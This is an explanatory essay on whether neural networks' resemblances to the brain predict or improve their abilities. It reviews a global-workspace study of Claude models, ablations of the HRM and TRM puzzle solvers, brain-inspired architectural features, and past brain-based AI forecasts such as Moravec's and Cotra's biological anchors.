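These findings are compatible. Tracking one's position in a small virtual room may be easy enough to have many solutions, and the extra demand for efficiency may rule most of them out. Cao and Yamins's principle would predict this. But if so, competence at path integration was not enough to produce the resemblance. Li, Deng and Wang (2020) report in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* that grid-like activity also arises in networks trained on tasks that have nothing to do with space. If they are right, the resemblance doesn't point to a particular competence either.

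### A workspace in a language model

Most of these comparisons concern how a brain represents a picture, a word or a place. A recent study looked for something closer to general reasoning. According to the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that all these systems can use. A person can talk about this information, hold it in mind and apply it to an unfamiliar problem.

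Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a similar division in the Claude language models made by their employer, Anthropic. They started from the idea that people can report what is in their workspace. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to calculate which pattern of activity in a given layer would make the model more likely to produce that word then or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any point in a text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that can be expressed as a combination of a few such patterns.

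They then replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model was reading a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. When they suppressed the J-space altogether, a model could still write fluently but had trouble with reasoning that takes several steps.

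The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory describes. It carries meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the layers onward, and accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activity. After a model processes a list of unrelated words, the J-space holds only about six of them. Later parts of the network amplify J-space patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones, which would help many different processes use them. Nobody designed this structure, and it was present before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant.

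Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing, on which brains and machines converge. They had an obvious reason to welcome the result, but they also proposed tests it could have failed. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, which the theory calls ignition. A faint image either becomes available for report or fades away, with little in between.

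Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by blending two countries into one ambiguous word. In the early layers, the activity varied smoothly as the proportions changed, but from the layer where the workspace seemed to begin, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Another proposed test required the model to connect the last word of a sequence with the first. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space makes this harder when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. People similarly need awareness to link events separated by a delay.

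These likenesses are better evidence than ones noticed afterwards, because the theory predicted them. But the sharp switch may not be unique to a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar boundaries in the middle layers of other networks.

Transformers also differ clearly from the brain. In people, signals loop back and forth to keep a thought active, whereas in a transformer they pass through the layers once for each word fragment. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to use special neurons with long axons for its workspace, but the J-space shares its units with everything else the model does. The model can also look up its earlier activity exactly, so it doesn't depend on a workspace to remember what it has just read. The method can only find content that corresponds to single words in the vocabulary, while people also think in images and movements.

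Gurnee and colleagues compare the models with a theory of the brain, which not all neuroscientists accept, rather than with brain recordings. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. But as evidence about competence, their study has an advantage over a prediction score, because they could remove the structure that resembles the brain's and see which abilities got worse, including flexible reasoning.

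### What a learned resemblance is evidence of

When a network trained only to recognise objects predicts the activity of neurons in monkey V4, that is some evidence that recognising objects helped to shape V4. We learn less about the network, because the researchers had already measured how well it recognises objects. Most of this research was meant to explain brains, and it can do that without helping anyone forecast what networks will do.

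A resemblance is useful for forecasting an ability only if it is less common in networks that turn out to lack that ability. A raw score on the language recordings is a poor guide, because untrained networks get part of it and lists of word meanings get much more. A vision network's score was a good indicator of its accuracy among the weak networks of 2014 but a poor one among the strong networks of 2023. Grids in a network show little about how well it tracks its position, since most of the networks that tracked their position had no grids.

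The workspace is more promising because it affects reasoning across many subjects, which is closer to intelligence in the sense of broad competence. But Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large, capable models, and they say they don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one or none. If small models that reason badly also have a workspace, finding one in a new model is no reason to expect it to reason well. If they lack one, and the workspace appears during training before the ability to reason does, it could be an early sign of an ability that tests have not yet detected.

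## Experiments that add or remove brain-like features

Recordings can show that a network resembles a brain, but not whether the resemblance makes the network better. Engineers can test this by building two versions of a network, one with a brain-like feature and one without, and comparing their performance. An experiment that removes or replaces part of a working system is called an ablation.

An ablation is informative only if the two versions of the network are otherwise alike. Suppose a network with a brain-like feature has 20 million weights and scores 60 per cent, while the version without it has 10 million and scores 55 per cent. The feature may have done nothing, since larger networks often do better anyway. The comparison is also unfair if one version does more computation, trains for longer, or if its designers spent far more time choosing its settings.

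Results also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained one puzzle-solving network twice with identical settings, and the two runs scored 70 and 85 per cent. A five-point difference between single runs of such a network could therefore easily be due to chance.

### A network with a fast part and a slow part

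The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a good test case because several groups have studied its components. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released it in June 2025. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) based the design on three features of the brain: higher areas of the cortex build on the work of lower ones, the levels run at different speeds, and signals loop back so that the brain can improve on its first response. They acknowledged that the model's parts do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

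HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer. Each module has its own state, a set of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. The fast module is meant to work out details and the slow one to plan. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's new state. After a second cycle, the program reads an answer from the slow module's state.

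An outer loop feeds both states back in and repeats the whole process up to 16 times, so that the network can refine its answer. During training, the program adjusts the weights after every round, and a small extra component learns when to stop.

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees two or three pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM has only 27 million weights, but it scored 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, a much larger language model from OpenAI. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size scored 21 per cent.

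The score almost doubled with the brain-like design, but the comparison could not show which of two changes had helped. Wang and colleagues had replaced the transformer with the two modules and added the system that decides how many rounds to run.

### The outer loop mattered more than the modules

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI competition, first tested HRM on 100 hidden puzzles. According to its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32 per cent, down from a claimed 41 per cent (40.3 in the HRM paper). The drop was larger than usual, but a model that had only fitted the public puzzles might have fallen to about 10 per cent. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 per cent, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

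ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two scored the same with only one round of the outer loop. HRM does more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead with more rounds.

Changing the number of rounds had a much larger effect. Going from one round to two, which allows a single refinement, added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives more exact figures from ARC Prize's analysis. The outer loop raised accuracy from 19 to 39 per cent, while the two modules raised it only from 35.7 to 39.

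These results count against the hierarchy of fast and slow modules, but not against every similarity to the brain. Feeding a network's state back into it is a form of recurrence, which brains also have and which Wang and colleagues named as one of their inspirations. If anything, ARC Prize's experiments support that part of the analogy.

They support it only weakly, though, because an engineer could think of such a loop without studying the brain. Computers have long solved equations by repeatedly improving a rough answer, and ARC Prize points out that an earlier network, the Universal Transformer, had a similar loop. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) describes an ordinary program that runs Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, at nearly 40 times the cost per puzzle, without making the network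 more like a brain.

HRM's loop also helped mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round. Extra rounds during the test added less. Most of HRM's gain on these puzzles seems to have come from better training, whereas Wang and colleagues had argued that feedback helps the brain by giving it time to refine its first response.

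Having time to refine an answer matters more in Sudoku. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four networks of about the same size on 500 very hard Sudokus. The two that repeatedly refined a single state had best scores of 51.4 and 48.4 per cent. A transformer without a loop solved almost none.

The fourth network, a GRU, solved none. A GRU is an older kind of recurrent network, so it has a loop, but it uses the loop to read through the puzzle rather than to go back over its answer. "Recurrence" is therefore too broad a term for what helped.

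HRM did slightly worse than the better of the two refining networks. This is not good evidence against HRM, because Rodrigues and Kang chose the saved version of each rival that scored best on the test puzzles, and did not retrain HRM. The choice of version mattered, since the leading rival's score fell from 51.4 to 25.4 per cent with further training.

### Removing the slow module

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and expanded the fast one from four layers to eight to compensate. The new network did as well as HRM or slightly better on Sudoku, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

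This result also bears on a learned resemblance to the brain that Wang and colleagues had reported. After training on Sudoku, the activity of HRM's slow module varied in about 90 independent ways, and that of the fast module in about 30. This ratio of three to one is close to the ratio of 2.25 to one between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM showed no such difference, so it came from training. But the network that Ge and colleagues tested solved Sudokus just as well without a slow module, and therefore without any difference between modules. Wang and colleagues had called their own evidence correlational.

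Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung, simplified HRM further. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses one two-layer network for both jobs, and it beat HRM on every test:

| Test | HRM (per cent) | TRM (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudokus | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Large mazes | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

Jolicoeur-Martineau complained that the HRM paper relied on biological arguments and had no table of ablations, which made it hard to tell what each part was for. The TRM paper has such a table for Sudoku. Using two separate networks instead of one lowers the score from 87.4 to 82.4 per cent, even though it doubles the number of weights.

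The largest effect in the table comes from a change in training. HRM saves memory by working out the slopes of the error only for the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues also considered this shortcut more biologically plausible, because it stores less past activity. TRM runs backpropagation through a whole cycle of updates, which is less brain-like. It scores 56.5 per cent with HRM's shortcut and 31 points more with its own method.

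TRM still keeps two states. Its score fell to 71.9 per cent with one state and to 77.6 per cent with seven. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that one state holds the current answer and the other holds the working that led to it, while a network with a single state has to fit both into the same numbers. This explanation would make sense to someone who had never heard of a brain, as Yudkowsky's test requires. Wang and colleagues were right that two states help, but they may have been wrong about the reason.

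The roles of HRM's states also change from task to task. Rodrigues and Kang found that in Sudoku the slow state holds the developing solution, and freezing the fast state made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast state carries most of the unfinished route. When they replaced it partway through with the fast state from a different maze, about half of the previously valid paths became invalid. So the labels "planner" and "worker" describe what the designers intended better than what the modules do.

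TRM is only about 4 per cent smaller than HRM when all their adjustable numbers are counted. According to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), HRM has 476 million and TRM 456 million. About 449 million of these in each system are in a table that gives every version of every ARC puzzle its own code. People often describe TRM as a quarter of HRM's size or less because they leave out this table. ARC Prize's comparison with a transformer is still fair, since both versions used the table. But comparing only HRM's other 27 million weights with the size of a language model makes HRM look smaller than it is.

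### Whether different speeds help

Researchers still disagree about whether separating fast and slow processes helps. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares separate fast and slow modules with a single shared module, keeping the total number of weights the same. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules had a small advantage on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. The two designs performed almost equally on arithmetic.

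Glass and colleagues tested the speeds themselves, without separate modules. Their network has one state of 512 numbers, and each number changes at its own rate:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

If the rate a is 1, the number copies the latest output. If a is 1/49, the number moves only a forty-ninth of the way towards the latest output, so it reflects many past outputs. The rates are spread between these limits, and the program reads the answer from the slower half of the numbers.

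The network solved 91.2 per cent of the Sudokus with this arrangement. It solved 81.9 per cent with a single rate of 1/7 for every number, and 55 per cent with every rate set to 1, which means no averaging. Most of the benefit came from averaging, but the range of speeds added another nine points. This is fairly good evidence that a mixture of fast and slow processes can help, since the three versions had the same number of weights and did the same amount of computation. It also partly supports Wang and colleagues' original idea, though this network had no separate planner.

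Two language models provide less clear evidence. *Harmonic* (2026) describes a model with three levels that work at different speeds, and reports that giving all three the same speed raised its prediction error from 8.178 to 8.679 bits per word fragment. But a standard network with the same number of weights had an error of 8.290, so the full design improved on it by only about 0.11 bits, compared with 0.5 over the single-speed version. The model also has a feature based on predictive coding, the theory that brain areas send each other only the errors in their predictions. Removing this feature made no measurable difference. *HRM-Text* (2026) is more favourable to HRM, and reports that a language model based on it did better on later tests than other looped designs.

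Mimir, another language model with HRM's structure, was trained with exactly two slow cycles. *Mimir* (2026) reports that changing this number in the finished model broke it, even when the total number of steps stayed the same, whereas changing the number of fast steps made it only gradually worse. This shows that the model had come to depend on having two slow cycles, but a network trained from the start with one or three might have worked just as well.

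The same caution applies to the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed a Claude model's J-space. To find out whether multi-step reasoning requires such a structure, researchers would have to train a model that never develops one.

### Features borrowed from vision

Convolution is the most successful feature that engineers have borrowed from the brain. Its two parts, local connections and shared weights, both reduce the number of weights a layer needs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and a layer with one unit per pixel, connecting every unit to every pixel takes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. Connecting each unit to only a 3 by 3 patch reduces this to about 7,000, and having all the units share the same weights reduces it to nine.

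Like the units in a convolutional network, neurons in the visual cortex each see only a patch of the image, but they don't share weights. In 2021 Roman Pogodin and colleagues argued that real neurons cannot share weights, because each synapse has its own strength. They also pointed out that networks with local connections but no weight sharing do significantly worse than convolutional ones. So an important part of convolution's success comes from weight sharing, which brains lack.

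Convolution's advantage also depends on how much data is available. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and treats them like the words in a sentence. When they trained it on about 1.3 million pictures, it was a few points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When they first trained it on 14 million to 300 million pictures, it matched or beat them. Convolution helped networks learn from fewer examples, but they could recognise objects well without it.

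Joel Dapello and colleagues, also in 2020, copied the visual cortex more closely. They replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Its simple and complex cells had the range of preferences that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys, and it included random noise like the variation in real neurons' firing. They tested the networks on pictures with ordinary damage, such as blur, and on adversarial pictures, with tiny changes calculated to make a network fail.

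The new front end raised average accuracy on these pictures by 18 points in a widely used network called ResNet-50. Almost all of the improvement was on adversarial pictures, where accuracy rose from about 16 to 51 per cent. Accuracy rose by only about a point on pictures with ordinary damage and fell by about four on undamaged ones. The gain in robustness is real, but the noise produced a good part of it, and random noise makes adversarial changes harder to calculate whether or not it resembles anything in a brain.

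### Dendrites, spikes and real wiring

Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi (2025) built networks whose units are arranged like dendrites feeding a cell body, with each dendrite receiving only a small part of the image. On several sets of small images, such as handwritten characters and items of clothing, these networks matched or beat ordinary ones while using far fewer weights. They were also less prone to memorising their training examples. The networks were more efficient, but at tasks that ordinary networks could already do. Restricting the connections saves weights in any network, so the fairest comparison is with a network that has equally few connections but no dendrites.

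Spiking networks, whose units send pulses instead of numbers, are mainly a way to save energy. An ordinary connection needs a multiplication and an addition every time the network runs, while a spiking connection needs only an addition, and only when a pulse arrives. Suppose that multiplying and adding uses 5 units of energy and adding alone uses 1. If a spiking network runs for four time steps and a pulse arrives in a fifth of them on average, the connection uses 0.8 units instead of 5. But if the network needs 50 steps to reach an answer, the connection uses 10 units, twice as much as an ordinary one. Both kinds of network also use energy to move data around the chip.

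Spikes also make training harder. A unit that either fires or doesn't has no useful slope for backpropagation to follow, so training programs usually substitute a smooth function when calculating the slope. Spiking networks trained this way have generally been almost as accurate as ordinary ones.

Other researchers have copied a brain's wiring instead of its neurons and compared it with a scrambled version. A good scrambled version preserves each neuron's number of connections. For example, if A connects to B and C connects to D, the researchers can swap the connections so that A connects to D and C connects to B. If the real wiring still does better, the difference must come from which neurons connect to which.

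The results so far are mixed. In 2022 Fabrizio Damicelli and colleagues used wiring from the brains of several species in networks that had to remember sequences. These networks did no better than random ones, and matched them only if the wiring was allowed enough randomness. In the same year Jacob Morra and Mark Daley used part of a fruit fly's connectome to predict a chaotic series of numbers. In four sets of trials, the fly's wiring gave either lower errors than random wiring or similar errors that varied less from run to run.

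A more recent study used the whole connectome of an adult fly to control a simulated fly's body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that the network learned from less practice and moved better than a version with scrambled wiring, a random network and an ordinary layered network. The comparison with scrambled wiring makes this a fairly strong test of whether the fly's specific wiring helps. But that wiring evolved to move a fly's body, so its success there is no reason to expect it to help with language or mathematics.

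### What kind of improvement

Most of the features that helped did so by making a network more efficient to run, quicker to learn or harder to fool. HRM is the exception, because its designers presented it as a step towards general reasoning and tested it on puzzles meant to measure that. But the system can only attempt a puzzle whose identifying code it has seen in training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples that came with the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when it also trained on 560 other puzzles. So most of its score came from training on the examples for the puzzles it had to solve, and relatively little from a skill that carried over between puzzles.

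HRM also performs unevenly within a single task. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that it can fail a Sudoku with only one empty square, and concluded that it seems to guess at solutions instead of reasoning towards them. TRM is no more general. The version that solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudokus solved none of the mazes, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had to use a different kind of layer for those.

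A system can score well on ARC-AGI-1 without a brain-like design. ARC Prize gave its third paper award in 2025 to CompressARC, which learns each puzzle from scratch by looking for the shortest description of it. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and scored 20 per cent, about the same as the HRM-sized transformer that Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

All of these networks are small compared with today's language models. Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks only when trained on far more photographs, so a feature may help a small network but not a large one, or the reverse. Training a leading language model twice, with and without one feature, would be expensive, and companies have little reason to publish the result.

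The published studies probably also make brain-like features look more useful than they are. Suppose 100 groups each add a different feature, and 10 of the features help. If the groups' tests detect 8 of those 10, and 5 per cent of the 90 useless features seem to help by chance, there will be 8 real successes and about 4 or 5 false ones. If only the groups with successes publish, readers will see about a dozen papers in favour of brain-like features and none of the failures. If the groups also tune their own networks more carefully than the ones they compare them with, 20 per cent of the useless features might seem to help, which would produce 18 false successes alongside the 8 real ones.

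Work by Glass and colleagues shows how much the training of a rival network can affect a comparison. The published program for training TRM on mazes rotated and flipped each maze to make more examples, but it sometimes marked a different route from the one counted as correct in the test. After they fixed this and adjusted the training, TRM's best score averaged 94.5 per cent instead of the published 85.3, slightly above the 94.2 of their own network. If they had used the published figure for TRM, they could have reported an improvement of nine points.

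## How predictions based on the brain have fared

Since 1958, people have used the brain to predict what neural networks will do, so we can compare many of their predictions with what happened. But a prediction that came true isn't automatically evidence for the resemblance, because it may have come true for another reason. For each prediction, we need to distinguish what the forecaster based on the brain and what they added.

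### The perceptron in 1958

In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which paid for his research, showed the perceptron to reporters. After about fifty attempts, a computer simulating it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported a prediction that later versions would recognise people and instantly translate speech into another language.

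Networks can now recognise faces and translate speech, so those two predictions came true after about sixty years. Rosenblatt correctly inferred from the brain that a machine made of simple units could learn to perceive if experience adjusted its connections. But the perceptron could not have done these things. Only one layer of its connections learned, whereas the networks that succeeded had many layers, and engineers trained them by backpropagation on far more data than anyone had in 1958. Nobody could have told from the likeness to the brain that all this would be necessary or how long it would take.

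### Moravec's date for human-level machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict that machines as intelligent as people would arrive around 2010. He started with the retina, because its computations are the best understood in the brain and robot vision programs do some of the same work. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match it. He judged that matching the whole brain would take roughly ten thousand times as much computation, or 10¹³ calculations a second. He then extended the trend in computer speeds and concluded that supercomputers would reach this figure by about 2010.

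Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule, but in 2010 programs still had trouble naming everyday objects in photographs. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a brain, but not the computation needed to train one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), OpenAI needed about 10²³ calculations to train GPT-3, its language model of 2020. A computer doing 10¹³ calculations a second would have taken about 320 years to train it.

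Yudkowsky made a more general objection in 2021, in an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters. He argued that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec could plot the available computing power on a graph but had no way to estimate the other two. He added that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky said he had made the same kind of mistake in 1999, when, at nineteen, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would surpass humans.

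The comparison with watts is a little unfair, because computing power limits what a network can do much more directly than electricity does. But Yudkowsky was right that a measurement of the brain alone isn't enough to predict a date.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged Moravec more kindly in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He took the forecast to be for 2010 to 2020 and called it impressive for a prediction made decades ahead about a technology with no roadmap. He was comparing it with the common assumption that such machines were nowhere near. The forecast looks even better now, because language models with broad abilities appeared in the early 2020s. But Moravec came close partly by luck, because he had left out the largest cost of building such machines.

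### Projects that simulated brains

Some projects tried to get intelligence by building a large enough imitation of the brain. Artificial Development, which Yudkowsky gave as an example of the thinking he opposed, announced a simulation called CCortex with up to 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections. That would have been about a quarter of the brain's neurons and a fifth of its connections. The company never demonstrated anything close to general intelligence. Since it published little, we can't tell whether the idea failed or the company never built what it had announced.

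In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he founded, for a programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter the following year criticising the project's aims and management, and it then turned towards databases and computing tools for researchers. In 2015 Markram's related Blue Brain project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

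Markram's forecast was wrong. The project showed how hard it is to make a faithful copy of a brain, but because nobody made one, it didn't show that such a copy would lack intelligence. Over the same ten years, engineers who copied very little biology went from networks that sorted photographs to ChatGPT. If a closer resemblance to the brain reliably brought more ability, we would have expected the project to produce more capable systems than those engineers did.

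### Sutskever's bet on large networks

The 2012 ImageNet competition was a quick and clear test of Sutskever's argument that ten layers should be enough to recognise objects. Programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. AlexNet was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, and the next best entry 26.2 per cent.

In 2014 he extended his prediction from photographs to language. He and two colleagues presented a network that translated English into French slightly better than a standard system of the time, and he claimed on one of his slides that a very big network with a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. The systems that later bore this out went well beyond his original argument. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and it runs through all of them again for every word fragment it writes.

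The comparison with the brain deserves some credit for this prediction, though it is hard to say how much. Before anyone had built a large enough network, the timing of neurons gave Sutskever a specific reason to expect it to have the ability he predicted. But he described the ten-step argument in interviews years after the prediction had succeeded, and people may remember their reasoning as neater than it was. Others also worked on deep networks without this argument. LeCun had been training convolutional networks since 1989, and by 2012 deep networks were already improving speech recognition.

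### The brain as a universal learner

Jacob Cannell, who wrote about AI and neuroscience online, argued in 2015 that the brain is a "universal learning machine". He disputed the view that it consists mainly of specialised mechanisms, each evolved for a particular task. In his account, people inherit a learning system, a rough layout, some basic drives and a few simple circuits, and learn nearly everything else.

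His best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported that they had rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people find their way by listening to echoes, which they process partly in areas that normally handle vision. If one area of cortex can learn another's job, both may learn by the same method.

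One reader objected that each brain area does the same job in nearly everyone, and that people with damage to one particular area may never fully regain the ability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that each area could end up with the same job in different people because of where its inputs arrive, and that people often recover abilities after a stroke.

Cannell predicted that simple learning methods, given enough data and fast hardware, would lead to general AI without engineers having to design a mechanism for each ability. His prediction has held up well. As the AI safety researcher Quintin Pope points out in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the transformer was designed for language but needs almost no changes to recognise images, process audio or find its way around a game.

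His expectations about design have done less well. He thought that if the brain is close to a pure learning machine, successful AI would very probably have a similar design. He paid particular attention to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that he believed direct signals between areas of cortex. The transformer's designers didn't copy them. He also thought general AI could arrive around the time engineers could train networks with about as many units and connections as the brain. Hinton estimated that language models had about a hundredth of the brain's connections but already knew more than any one person.

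The ferret experiment is useful evidence from the brain because it concerns how the cortex learns rather than what it looks like. But Cannell also pointed out that by 2015 simple learning methods were already beating other approaches at vision, speech and Atari games. Someone who didn't know about the ferret experiment could have made much the same prediction from those results.

### Cotra's biological anchors

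Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts how Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Unlike Moravec, Cotra included the computing power needed to train a network to match the brain, which she calculated from estimates of how many weights it would need and how many examples it would take to train them. She repeated the exercise with several other biological quantities, or "anchors", including all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. She then worked out when a project could afford each amount of computing power, and her weighted average gave a median date of about 2050.

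In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast for Astral Codex Ten. She had been right that progress would come mainly from more computing power, and had roughly predicted how much companies would spend on it. But she had expected "effective" computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

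The difference in growth rates has a large effect because growth compounds. If the target is a trillion times the effective computing power available in 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would reach it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year in about 12. Cotra's own model was more detailed, but the same difference made its predicted date too late.

Most of the error came from her estimate of how fast training methods would improve. She relied mainly on a study that found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, with a halving every two to three years. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Methods for training the most advanced models improved much faster, roughly tripling in efficiency each year. Matching AlexNet was an old, easy task on which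 most of the possible improvements had already been made.

So the most important mistake had nothing to do with the brain. Alexander also found that the choice of anchor made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the result. The forecast was therefore a weak test of comparisons with the brain, and would have been even if it had succeeded.

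*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) criticises the anchors more harshly. Microscopic worms called nematodes account for more than 90 per cent of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, although what they computed had no effect on how humans evolved. The essay compares Cotra's average to an economic forecast that includes both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, the reader would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. This criticism of the method is fair, but it doesn't explain why the date was wrong.

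When the economist John Crox put more recent growth figures into an updated version of Cotra's model, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander notes that this matches what many people now expect. That agreement doesn't confirm the corrected forecast, which nobody can check until 2030.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and Karnofsky's reply

In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky argued that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He said engineers would use computing power so differently from brains that comparing the two could not be informative. He also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that people always predict AI is thirty years away, as Cotra had.

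Karnofsky replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's estimate was meant to limit how late human-level AI would probably arrive. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, by the time somebody could afford it, they would probably have built human-level AI that way or more cheaply. Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had identified but still found the method useful for this purpose. He also thought the record of past forecasts fitted Platt's law only loosely.

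This version of the argument is easier to defend but much harder to refute, because an upper limit of 2050 is compatible with human-level AI arriving in 2027 or in 2049. The argument also requires the brute-force method to work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size Cotra's figures required, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, at about what he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that something fairly close to GPT would be a strong contender.

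Karnofsky has done better on that point so far. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4, and many still use versions of the transformer. Yudkowsky did better on the date, since he expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did. His argument for an earlier date did not depend on the brain. He thought that if the current approach was going to take until 2050, people would probably find a faster one first.

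Whether researchers have found a new method depends on what counts as new. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that models improved faster than Cotra expected partly because companies began letting them work through a problem at length before answering, and that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count. Yudkowsky had not said how large a change would have to be, so the record can't show which view is right.

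### What networks can do in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 the news outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. The model then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch said the test could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

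ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of competence on new tasks. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the aim and how to achieve it. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. ARC Prize reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing what it remembers. The second figure measures the network and that software together, and ARC Prize does not claim that either result shows general intelligence.

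Models can also work on longer tasks. The research organisation METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. But failing half of such tasks would be unacceptable in many jobs.

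Some researchers still doubt that this approach will lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to it, according to a September 2026 article in Alliancy. He helped to develop convolutional networks, and his objection is to relying on models that learn mainly from text, not to neural networks in general. In the same month, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence.

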